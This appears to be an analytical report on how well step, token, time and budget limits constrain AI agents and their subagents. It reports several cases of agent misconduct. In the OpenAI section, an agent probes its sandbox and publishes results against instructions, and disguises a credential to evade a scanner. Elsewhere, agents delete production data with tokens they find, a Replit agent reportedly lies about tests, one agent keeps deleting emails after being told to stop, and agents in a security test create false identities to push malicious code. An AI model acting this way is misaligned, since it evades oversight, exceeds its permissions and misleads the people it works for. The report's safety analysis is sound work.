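Cutting an agent's token limit on FrontierMath from 10 million to 1 million would lower its score by about 12 points on average, although the drop varies widely between models. On HealthBench, an agent with 16,000 tokens does almost as well as one with 10 million. A token limit would therefore do little to stop an agent from giving dangerous medical advice, because the advice fits well within any limit an operator is likely to choose.

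The effect of raising a limit depends on how high it already is. The two software tests usually have large allowances, so raising them adds little. But UK AISI found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%.

*Evo-Bench* (2026) is one of the few tests in which researchers varied the step limit. In it, models try to improve the software that runs other agents. Raising the limit from 500 steps to 750 and then 1,000 improved the overall scores of both models tested, Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2. The time allowed also rose, from 24 hours to 36 and then 48, so the gain may not come from the extra steps alone.

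A limit on each run does not stop an operator from starting the agent again. McFadyen and colleagues calculated what happens when several shorter attempts share a fixed number of tokens. Splitting the tokens this way worked best on the medical and expert questions, where each attempt stands alone, and worst on tasks where the agent changes files or programs and has to build on its earlier work. A limit per run therefore restricts tasks of the second kind even when an operator allows many runs, at least if each run starts from scratch.

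The software around the model can also determine whether a limit matters. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compares programs that run coding agents, all of which cap the length of a single model response. When a response reaches the cap, Anthropic's Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. In one set of tasks, 34 OpenCode trials ended at the cap, and 33 of them failed. Claude Code reached its cap in 52 trials, but only one ended there. With a higher cap on the tasks where OpenCode had stopped this way, its passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, though the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.076).

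### Limits of 20, 30 and 40 steps

*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested step limits directly. Its agents work in a simulated workplace where other agents have left outdated or contradictory reports. In one example, another agent claims that a new software release is working, while the monitoring screens show it failing. The agent has to find out which is true and then fix the problem.

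The benchmark has 600 tasks. Lai and colleagues recorded a working solution for each one. These solutions take about 10 steps on average and at most 18. They told the agents the step limit in advance. An agent passed a task only if it met every requirement.

| Model | Passed, 20 steps | Passed, 30 steps | Passed, 40 steps | Stopped by the 20-step limit | Stopped by the 40-step limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
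| Claude Opus 5 | 25.2% | 25.7% | 27.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.8% | 20.7% | 21.3% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.3% | 26.0% | 27.2% | 40.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 18.5% | 23.5% | 25.0% | 24.7% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.8% | 19.0% | 29.2% | 66.8% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.0% | 10.0% | 13.0% | 89.2% | 44.0% |

A 20-step limit mostly restricted the weaker models. Claude Opus 5 almost never reached it, and doubling it raised the model's pass rate by only 1.8 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached it in nine runs out of ten. When given more steps, it often reread files and repeated commands, and nearly half of its runs were still unfinished at 40 steps. With reasoning effort set to low instead of high, it reached the 20-step limit in 38.7% of runs, and its pass rate rose from 3.0% to 13.5%.

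Gemini 3.8 Flash was an exception. Its pass rate was second from last at 20 steps but the highest of any model in the study at 40. With 60 steps, it passed 30.7% of the tasks and hit the limit in only 3.3% of runs. It used the extra steps to check evidence and carry out fixes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which Lai and colleagues ran only with a 40-step limit, passed 28.7% and used 26 steps on average. A 20-step limit would probably have cut off many of its runs, unless it had taken fewer steps after being told of the lower limit.

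In UK AISI's hacking tests, newer and stronger models gained more from larger allowances than older ones did, which is the opposite of the first pattern. The two sets of results are compatible because a limit restricts only an agent that could succeed but needs more steps than it has. A strong model finishes an easy task before reaching the limit, and extra steps don't help a weak model on a task that is far too hard for it. The agent that is restricted could just as easily be careful as weak.

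This is not very reassuring about harm. A limit of 20 steps won't stop an agent from doing damage that takes ten, however many confused agents it stops. Pass rates also measure only finished work, and an agent that fails the task may already have sent a wrong message or changed the wrong setting.

### Human hours and agent steps

METR, a research organisation, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may work for more or less than two hours on such a task, and the horizon does not correspond to any particular number of steps.

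UK AISI compared the time a person would take on a task with the fewest tokens any agent had needed for it, using 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks. Tasks that would take a person ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens, with wide variation around the trend.

Converting tokens into steps adds more uncertainty. If the first prompt holds 1,900 tokens and each step adds 500, as in the `auth.ts` example, an agent can take 96 steps before it reads 2.5 million tokens. If each step adds 2,000 because the agent reads longer files, it can take only 49. The number of steps also depends on the model. On the CLASHarness tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 took 10.6 steps on average under a 20-step limit, and GPT-6 Astra took 26.1 under its 40-step limit.

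Time horizons depend on the token limit that testers set. Raising the limit on UK AISI's hacking tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated 80% time horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to about 14.

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord read METR's data as showing a constant failure rate, meaning that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work a task contains. The formula is the same as the one for accidents above, with human minutes in place of steps. If an agent's 50% horizon is *H*, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is 2^(−*t*/*H*). With a horizon of one hour, the agent would complete a half-hour task 71% of the time, a two-hour task 25% of the time and an eight-hour task about once in 256 attempts.

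If the failure rate is constant, agents will usually fail at long harmful projects even without a limit, but that protection weakens quickly as horizons grow. An agent with a horizon of eight hours instead of one would complete the eight-hour project half the time.

Later evidence only partly supports this picture. Lai and colleagues tested whether an agent that failed one requirement of a task was more likely to fail another. On tasks whose recorded solution took 12 or more steps, they found almost no connection, as expected if errors were independent. But on tasks of nine steps or fewer, 11 of the 15 models tended to fail several requirements together. In the software study described earlier, an agent was also far more likely to take a wrong step just after another wrong step.

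A token limit alone can also make success fall with task length, because agents run out of tokens first on the longest tasks. Under UK AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest hacking tasks in every attempt. Without the limit, it solved the sixth in every attempt too. The limit caused the failures on that task, which a constant chance of error would not explain.

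Even an accurate failure rate per minute of human work would not give a failure rate per step. If an agent writes one script that does an hour of a person's work, that single step carries an hour's worth of risk.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case where run length clearly mattered. The company had built a model to work on its own for very long periods and was using it only internally. About two months earlier, it had announced that this model had disproved a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

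In one evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few training steps as possible. It improved the result considerably by finding a better schedule for reducing the size of the adjustments during training. It had been told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it instead followed the contest's instructions, which ask for results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

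The agent's sandbox should have blocked access to the outside, but the agent spent an hour looking for a way around this, found one and published the result. Earlier models had given up on publishing at this point. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record entries cite it, including one by another company's model.

A time limit could have prevented the publication, but only if it had ended the run within that hour, and the operator would have had to choose the limit without knowing when the research would be done. Suppose that research of this kind takes between 5 and 20 hours. A limit of 20 hours lets the slowest run finish but leaves the fastest one 15 hours to look for a way out. With a limit of 5 hours, few runs would produce a result. The model was also meant for long work such as the result on the Erdős conjecture, and a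 limit short enough to rule out an hour of further attempts would rule out much of that work.

A better counter would start when the sandbox first blocks the agent and would allow only a few more attempts. This would have affected the research much less, because the research did not require the agent to get past any restriction. But such a counter limits attempts at one kind of action instead of the length of the run. It also needs software that can recognise those attempts. OpenAI had already limited where the agent could post, and that limit failed because the sandbox had a gap.

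In a second case, the agent tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a scanner blocked the attempt, the agent disguised its credential until the scanner no longer detected it. OpenAI uses this case to argue that each action can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve. The sequence doesn't require a long run, so a step limit might not have stopped it.

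OpenAI paused access and changed its safeguards rather than simply shortening runs. It wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that reviews the whole run so far and can pause it until the user has looked at it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of earlier situations, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. It judged the missed actions low-severity and restored limited access. These are the company's own judgements, and it published no rates.

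One of the actions the safeguards missed was a single command that would have ended every process the agent had permission to end. It timed out before taking effect.

### Runaway loops

Step limits work best against agents that repeat themselves. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) lists 63 confirmed cases across 21 frameworks, from 2023 to 2026, in which agents overran their budgets. Each case is based on a public GitHub issue or a statement from a user or maintainer, and some include the loss in dollars. Two people classified the reports independently and agreed on 89% of them, but they agreed much less often about the causes.

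The catalogue cannot show how common overruns are. Khan searched only public records, and only for cases in which something had gone wrong, so the catalogue leaves out uneventful runs and problems that companies kept private.

A typical loop retries a failing request for a few cents each time. At 3 cents per attempt and one attempt every two seconds, it costs $54 an hour and about $2,600 over a weekend. A limit of 25 steps, with one attempt per step, stops the loop after it has spent 75 cents.

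A bill like this pays for wasted computation, which this report doesn't count as harm. But a loop can also repeat an action that affects other people. If a faulty agent issues the same $100 refund at every step, a 25-step limit caps the loss at $2,500, the *N* × *h* bound.

Simple software is enough to keep a single agent within its budget. Khan built a library that checks budgets and compared it with a four-line Python counter. Neither let a single agent exceed its limit in 30 runs. The library did better only when agents shared a budget with agents they had started.

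Both set aside the estimated price of each model call before making it, and refuse the call if the estimate exceeds what remains. This avoids the small overshoot that occurs when software adds up costs afterwards. By default, the library's estimate is four to six times the actual cost. An operator who pays in advance for 1,000 runs a day averaging $0.50 each would have to set aside about $3,000 a day to cover $500 of use. The guarantee also does not apply to reasoning models, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the cap on a response's length does not cover.

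Choosing the limit is harder than enforcing it. Irregular suggests looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is high when the limit is so low that few runs finish, and it rises again when hopeless runs go on too long. In Lai and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $4.44 per solved task with a limit of 20 steps, $4.40 with 30, $3.50 with 40 and $3.71 with 60. The 40-step limit was the cheapest of the four, but it may not be the safest, because cost per success leaves out any damage the agent does.

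Another option is to detect loops directly and end only those runs. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, a second model compared each agent's successive answers and ended the run when three or more in a row meant the same thing. This catches an agent that repeats itself, but not one that tries something new after each failure.

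## How much damage fits in one action or a few?

A step limit can stop an agent that keeps repeating a harmful request, but it helps little when the first request does the damage. That happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company whose software is used by car rental firms for reservations, payments and customer records.

### The PocketOS deletion

The fullest account comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He was using Cursor, a program for writing code with an agent, and the model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Without being asked to delete anything, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway.

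To do this, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that works as a password for software, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for the company's services. He did not know that it also permitted every other operation on his Railway account, including deletion. The agent sent one request containing the command `volumeDelete` and the identifier of the volume that held the production database, which contained the customers' live data. Railway's software deleted the volume without asking for confirmation, and the backups disappeared with it. Crane says this took nine seconds.

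At first, the newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next day was a Saturday, and customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage, but Crane says that after 30 hours Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data, and that by then his customers were running on the old backup. He later posted that he had the data back, according to Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026).

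### Where the founder and the host disagree

In Railway's post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab agrees with Crane that the agent found a stored token and used it to delete the volume with one request. He also concedes that the request had no undo. Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse it, but deletion through its API (the interface that programs use) took effect immediately.

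Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether the token could have been narrower. Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower kinds existed and that this token had the widest scope, though he concedes that the setup process did not make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes for a customer's own scripts cover one workspace, project or environment, but Crane wanted one that could only change web addresses. If those addresses belonged to the live system, a token for that environment might still have allowed the deletion.

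They also disagree about the backups. Crane cites Railway's documentation, which warns that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps separate copies at another site in case of disaster, and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable to the customer. The recovery supports his claim that another copy existed. But Crane could not reach that copy himself, and he had no way of knowing on the Saturday that he would get the data back. Each man also had an interest in his version, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Abdelwahab was defending his employer's product.

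Crane then asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the rules it had broken. This answer is poor evidence of why the agent acted, though many headlines called it a confession. The model wrote it after the fact, in reply to an accusing question, and Crane's post contains nothing that would check it. The answer does help show what instructions the agent had, because Crane confirms that the rules it quoted match Cursor's and his own. Business Today adds that the agent had misread an order to "clean up unused resources", but no such order appears in Crane's post.

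### Would a step limit have prevented it?

Crane gives no step count, but the shortest sequence that fits his post has about four steps: the action that exposed the mismatch, a search for a token, a look at the file that held it, and the deletion. A limit of three would have prevented the deletion, but it would also have cut off the closing report in the four-step repair of `auth.ts`. The default limit of 10 in OpenAI's software would have allowed the deletion with six steps left. If the agent had put the search and the deletion into one script, even a limit of two would not have prevented it.

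A higher limit could still have prevented the deletion by luck. If the mismatch had come up at step 23 of a run limited to 25, the agent would have reached the limit after reading the token at step 25. But the task would have been unfinished, so the person in charge would probably have started another run with the mismatch and the token still in place. A time limit has the same weakness, because no useful one is as short as nine seconds.

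### Other deletions

Several other developers have lost data this way since 2025. Press reports describe the destructive action but seldom give the number of steps the agent took.

| Case | Destructive action | Reported duration | What happened to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Deletion from a live database | Not given | Recovered by the user |
| DataTalks.Club, early 2026 | One infrastructure command | Not given | Restored after about 24 hours |
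| PocketOS, April 2026 | One API request | 9 seconds | Recovered within days |
| Sebastien Guillemot, August 2026 | Cleanup step in a test | Stopped partway | Mostly pieced together again |
| Reddit user, September 2026 (alleged) | Cleanup of a test folder | 103 seconds | No recovery reported |

The Replit case took place during a 12-day experiment by Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, with an agent from the software company Replit. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent "reportedly" deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. Replit has since confirmed the deletion, and NDTV (2025) reproduces a post in which Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, calls it "unacceptable". Lemkin also alleges that the agent invented data and lied about test results. The agent told him that he could not roll the database back,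 yet he recovered the data, as Fortune (2025) reports, which is another reason to distrust what agents write about their own accidents.

In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course site DataTalks.Club, describes how Claude Code deleted his live system with one command. He manages his servers with Terraform, a tool that keeps a list of everything it has set up and deletes everything on that list when given the command `terraform destroy`. On a new laptop the list was missing, so Claude Code began building a second copy of the whole system. Grigorev stopped it and told it to delete only the new copies, which it did one at a time. Meanwhile he copied an archive from his old laptop, and the agent unpacked the original list into the working folder. It then suggested replacing the separate deletions with one `terraform destroy`. Grigorev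 agreed, not knowing that the list now included his live system. The command removed the database and its snapshots, and with them 2.5 years of records, according to Tom's Hardware. Amazon, which hosted the site, had kept a hidden copy.

Deleting items one at a time took more steps than the single command, but it was safer because it gave Grigorev many chances to notice a mistake instead of one. A tight step limit would have favoured the single command, and an agent told to finish in few steps has a reason to choose it. These cases don't show how often agents do this under a limit.

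The largest number of files comes from the weakest source, a Reddit post that has since disappeared. In it, a developer claimed that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his working files. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* has "allegedly" in its headline and gives the time as 103 seconds. The outlet's other report, *I broke something*, describes 11 repair jobs, ten of which went well. The last one had to rebuild a test folder containing 614 links to the live files. The cleanup followed those links and removed about 55,550 files, including some 7,300 that the developer did want deleted.

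If that account is accurate, the cleanup deleted about 540 files a second. The three-minute command timeout in UK AISI's example would not have interrupted it, and a 30-second timeout would have allowed about 16,000 deletions.

A person watching the screen may also be too slow to prevent the damage. A developer named Guillemot asked Claude for a script that would safely delete agents' leftover files. The script passed a test of whether it would refuse to delete his home directory, but the test's cleanup step then reused the same variable and began deleting the 700-gigabyte directory. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that he stopped the process, but too late.

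Damage that builds up over many actions is easier to cap. In February 2026 an agent began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails in the inbox of Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, and continued after she told it to stop. A software-enforced limit on the number of emails it could remove would have kept most of them in the inbox.

### What makes one action large

The destructive commands in these cases were short, and most looked like harmless ones. A request to delete a test volume differs from the PocketOS request only in the identifier. `terraform destroy` would have done what Grigorev wanted if it had used the new list. Docker describes a user's report in which Claude ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three names are project folders, but `~/` is the user's whole home directory, including documents, photographs and stored passwords. How much such a command affects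 depends on what its names point to when it runs.

Single actions other than deletion can also be large. The amount of a payment is one field in a request, so sending $90,000 takes no more steps than sending $90. One message to a mailing list may reach 50,000 people. Deploying a new version of a program changes it for every user at once. If an online shop takes 1,000 orders an hour and a new version undercharges each by $5, that one deployment loses the shop $30,000 in six hours.

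Granting a permission has no visible effect at first. When an agent makes a folder public, it takes one action, and the harm comes when strangers copy the contents. A count of the agent's actions doesn't include their downloads.

| One action | What sets its size | What can be put back |
|---|---|---|
| Delete files or records | How many items match | Everything, if a separate copy exists |
| Make a payment | The amount | The money, if the recipient or bank returns it |
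| Send to a mailing list | The number of recipients | Nothing, though a correction can follow |
| Deploy software | Users and time until someone notices | The old version, but not the faulty transactions |
| Grant a permission | What it opens, and to whom | The setting, but not the copies already taken |
| Publish private data | How many people copy it | The page, but not the copies |

### Why undoing matters more than counting

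Suppose again that an agent can destroy a database worth $2 million. If the host keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours, and each mistaken deletion costs $500 in lost business before someone reverses it, 50 deletions cost $25,000, just over 1% of the cost of one permanent deletion. Being able to undo deletions lowers *h* in the bound *N* × *h*, while a step limit lowers only *N*.

The deletions in the table above were similar, but the losses differed, mainly because of which copies survived. Crane and Grigorev got their data back because their hosts held a copy that the agent could not touch. Guillemot recovered most of his from version histories, session logs and other traces. The Reddit user apparently had no copy elsewhere, and the cleanup also destroyed his project's version history, which was stored in the same set of folders. Claude Code's undo function covers changes made with the agent's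 own editing tools but not files deleted by shell commands, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi*.

A backup therefore protects only against actions that cannot reach it. In the earlier example, a serious loss took two deletions, one of the file and one of its backup. At PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, one command removed both the database and the backups the owner was counting on, so a limit of one action would not have prevented the loss. Grigorev now copies his database every night to storage outside both the database service and Terraform's list. The schedule matters too, because restoring a backup loses any data added after it was made. With a nightly copy, that is at most a day of bookings, whereas Crane at first faced a gap of three months.

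An undo window also has to be longer than the time it takes someone to notice the mistake. Since the incident, Railway has applied its 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, so such a window would have closed on Sunday afternoon. Crane noticed almost immediately, but a company whose staff came back on Monday would have found the data gone. Less obvious errors, such as wrong prices in a table that nobody checks, can go unnoticed for longer than 48 hours.

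### How common irreversible actions are

Like Khan's catalogue of budget overruns, the cases above are public reports of failures, so they cannot show how often such failures happen. The best available figure comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The company had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents, judging each call from its context. About 0.8% of the calls, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

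Most of these were presumably intended, so 0.8% is not a rate of harm. It also doesn't show how many agents take irreversible actions, because Anthropic sampled calls, not agents. If one agent makes 99 file edits and another sends a single email, 1% of the calls are irreversible but half the agents have done something irreversible. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample over-represents work with many successive calls, such as software projects, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering.

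Claude's judgements also depend on what it could see. A `volumeDelete` request was final on 24 April, but a few days later, after Railway changed its software, the same request was reversible for 48 hours. The text of the request would not show the difference. Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data by hand for privacy reasons. It also could not always tell real actions from tests, and it believes many of the riskiest-looking calls came from security evaluations.

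Anthropic also found that 73% of calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. It treats this as an upper limit because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Human involvement is also weak protection, since Grigorev himself approved the command that deleted his database.

The study also measured how long agents work, using Claude Code sessions in which a person was present. The median run, from when Claude starts until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of runs lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from 25 minutes the previous autumn. A 45-minute limit would have affected about one run in 1,000. The PocketOS deletion took about a fifth as long as the median run.

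Experienced users let Claude run without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they also interrupt it more often, in 9% of runs compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to actively monitoring them. Monitoring can catch slow damage, such as the emptying of Yue's inbox, but a nine-second deletion is usually over before anyone can react.

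Because few actions are irreversible, a check on those actions alone would interrupt people only about eight times in 1,000 calls. But we can infer much less about total harm from that low share. Suppose that one irreversible call in 100,000 is a disaster. A sample with 8,000 irreversible calls would then contain no disaster about 92% of the time, while a billion calls at the same rates would include about 80 disasters.

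### Unsanctioned actions in a security test

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives a much higher figure. In late July 2026, the institute was comparing seven models on two simulated networks, in 122 runs, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. In 10 of the runs, agents had taken 19 actions outside the scope of the test, aimed at real people and organisations.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took no such actions in 44 combined runs, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 6.6% of runs. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, so they provide less independent evidence than 19 separate incidents would.

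In that effort, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. He refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. The effort took many steps, so a low enough limit could have ended it early, but that limit would also have ended the legitimate part of the test, which takes many steps too. The one large action, accepting the code into a project that other people install, was up to the maintainer.

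These rates do not carry over to ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it had to leave the permitted scope to solve the task, although a few agents left it even with correct instructions. AISI's 8% and Anthropic's 0.8% are not comparable either. AISI counted runs with at least one forbidden action, while Anthropic counted individual irreversible calls, most of which were probably what the user wanted.

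## Does a limit hold when an agent delegates work?

Many agents can start subagents, which do part of a task and report back. The parent starts a subagent with a tool call, so the parent's counter records one call. But according to Microsoft's *agents as tools*, each delegation is a full agent invocation, and the subagent takes its own steps.

Suppose every agent may take 50 steps and start 10 subagents, down to two levels below the first agent. The first agent can start 10 subagents, and they can start 100 more. Together, these 111 agents can take 50 × (1 + 10 + 100) = 5,550 steps, although each stays within its limit of 50. If each step can issue one refund of up to $100, the bound *N* × *h* rises from $5,000 for one agent to $555,000 for all 111.

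| Levels of subagents | Agents | Total steps | Largest total of refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | $5,000 |
| 1 | 11 | 550 | $55,000 |
| 2 | 111 | 5,550 | $555,000 |
| 3 | 1,111 | 55,550 | $5,555,000 |

With *b* subagents per agent and *d* levels of delegation, a limit of *N* steps per agent allows *N* × (1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d*) steps in total. Without a limit on depth, this total can grow indefinitely. Without a limit on the number of subagents, an agent could start one in each of its 50 steps, and two levels of delegation would then allow 127,550 steps.

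Delegation makes accidents more likely by allowing more steps, but it doesn't make the worst single action worse, since one agent can destroy a database as thoroughly as 111 can. If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of a harmful error, the chance of at least one such error is 4.9% in 50 steps and 99.6% in 5,550.

Delegation also weakens the protection that a very low limit gives against harms that take several actions. In the earlier example, a limit of four actions ruled out a five-action attack on a database. But one subagent can read the password, log in and turn off the backups. A second can log in with the same password, delete the existing backups and delete the database. Each takes three actions, which is within the limit.

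### Why a time limit doesn't help much

A time limit on the whole run covers every subagent, but it doesn't limit how much they do in that time, because they can work in parallel. As Anthropic explains in its guide to subagents, independent subtasks that run in parallel take only as long as the slowest one.

Suppose an agent takes one step every 12 seconds. A ten-minute limit allows it 50 steps, but if 20 subagents work alongside it at the same pace for the whole ten minutes, the group takes 1,050. Doubling the number of subagents would nearly double the steps, and the run would still last ten minutes.

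The working limit in Inspect has the same weakness, because working time, as UK AISI defines it, can never exceed clock time. Ten subagents that work in parallel for six minutes each add six minutes to the total, not sixty. A limit on tokens or money doesn't have this problem if one counter covers all the agents.

### How software counts subagents

In Inspect, a tester can turn an agent into a tool for another agent and set limits on it. The limits apply to each call separately. If the tester allows a web-searching agent 500,000 tokens and the main agent calls it ten times, the searches can use 5 million tokens. When a search reaches its limit, Inspect reports this to the main agent and lets the run continue, so the main agent can call the tool again with another 500,000 tokens.

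A limit on the whole sample prevents this. In Inspect, token and turn limits stack, so each model call counts toward every limit that encloses it. With a sample limit of 2 million tokens, the main agent and its ten searches share that total. Message limits don't stack, so a parent's message limit does not restrict a subagent that has its own.

In Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, the model decides when to start subagents and how many. By default, Anthropic allows three levels of subagents and at most 20 running at once. The limit of 20 applies to every subagent the model starts, but it doesn't cap the total, because a new one can start whenever another finishes. If 20 are always running and each lasts two minutes, 600 subagents run in an hour.

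The SDK's spending limit applies to the total, including what the subagents spend. When spending reaches the limit, the software blocks new subagents, stops those running in the background and ends the run. Developers can also set a maximum number of turns for each kind of subagent, as Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains, but that does not limit the group's total turns.

Claude Opus 5 starts subagents more readily than earlier models. When it runs with Claude Code's standard prompt, Anthropic adds an instruction not to use subagents unless someone asks for them. Anthropic still advises developers to set limits, because the instruction influences the model's behavior but doesn't enforce a limit.

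Other programs limit the shape of the tree. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, allows each agent five active subagents by default. Each subagent that starts others gets its own allowance, so two levels can hold 5 + 25 = 30 active subagents. ClickHouse, a database company that also offers agent software, allows ten listed subagents per parent and a depth of five. If every parent called each of its subagents once, the tree would contain 111,111 agents, which could take more than 5 million steps at 50 steps each.

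| Limit | What it covers | Does it cap the group's total? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect, limit on an agent used as a tool | One call to that agent | No |
| Inspect, token or turn limit on the sample | All agents in the sample | Yes |
| Claude Agent SDK, turns of a subagent | One subagent | No |
| Claude Agent SDK, subagents running at once | All subagents, at one moment | No |
| Claude Agent SDK, spending | The main agent and all subagents | Yes, apart from a small overshoot |
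| OpenClaw, active subagents | One parent, at one moment | No |

### One budget for all the agents

Budget conservation is the rule that an agent and all its subagents together may not use more than the original limit. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) sets out a version of this rule. It opens with a case from late 2025 in which a team ran four agents without limits. Two of the agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000.

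In this scheme, each agent works under a contract that specifies its task, its tools, its time and its budget for each resource. An agent that delegates writes a contract for each subagent, and the budgets it hands out may not add up to more than its own. For example, an agent with 50 steps could keep 10 and give 4 to each of 10 subagents. A subagent that delegated further would have to give up some of its 4 steps. The total stays at 50 instead of 5,550, however many levels of subagents there are.

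Ye and Tan suggest dividing the budget equally, in proportion to the estimated difficulty of each part, or according to what each agent requests, up to a cap. They also hold back a reserve of 10–15% for coordination and surprises. When an agent finishes, its unused budget returns to a shared pool. Suppose the budget is 100,000 tokens, the reserve is 10,000 and three subagents get 30,000 each. If the first uses only 18,000, the unused 12,000 join the reserve, so the other two can draw on 22,000 extra tokens.

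Ye and Tan acknowledge that a single large call can exceed a contract's budget, because the software checks use only between actions. The spending limits described earlier can be exceeded in the same way.

Parallel work can increase this overshoot. Suppose ten subagents share one budget that has $1 left. If all ten check the total before any finishes its next call, all ten will go ahead and, at $0.50 a call, spend $5. Giving each subagent its own share avoids this race, but each can still exceed its share by one call.

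### What the tests of Agent Contracts measured

Ye and Tan tested contracts on 70 programming problems, 31 easy and 39 medium. One agent wrote a solution, and another ran the tests and either approved it or asked for changes. The agents attempted each problem twice. Under a contract, they had 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds, and they saw how much of their budget remained. Without a contract, they had no token limit and up to six rounds.

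| Result | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per problem | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Average rounds | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The contract cut token use by 90% and made it far more predictable. The token limit probably contributed little, because the average run under a contract used only about 7% of its 50,000 tokens. The savings more likely came from the lower limit on rounds and from telling the agents about their budget. The experiment changed all of these at once, so their effects can't be separated.

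Of 70 problems, the agents solved 42 without a contract and 37 with one. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13), but the sample is too small to distinguish a serious loss from no loss. A rough calculation from that *p*-value puts the effect of contracts on the success rate between a loss of about 16 percentage points and a gain of about 2.

The second experiment tested delegation more directly. Three agents worked one after another on each of 50 research topics. The first gathered material, the second analysed it and the third wrote a report. They shared at most 100,000 tokens, and the first could make no more than six web searches. Ye and Tan found no case in which the agents' budgets added up to more than the total. The software enforces that rule by adding up the budgets as it assigns them, so this result mostly confirms that the software works.

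In one trial, an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 when the software stopped it. Ye and Tan count this as a success for enforcement because the agent stopped. But the 16,000-token overshoot was more than even a 15% reserve on the 100,000-token budget would have covered. If the other agents had used their full shares, the group would have exceeded its budget.

The quality of the research reports varied much less under contracts, but one failed run without a contract accounts for most of the difference. The agents wrote solutions to practice problems and reports on general topics, and the two experiments measured tokens, rounds and quality, not harm. An agent could stay within budgets like these and still delete a file that someone needed.

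### Checking the budgets before the run

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) describes software that plans which agents will work on a programming task. Before any model call, the software checks the budgets and rejects the plan if they don't fit. Each budget covers steps, tool calls, tokens, seconds, retries and handoffs to other agents.

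An agent's own use plus the budgets of its direct subagents may not exceed the agent's budget in any of the six parts. If every agent follows this rule, the whole group stays within the first agent's budget.

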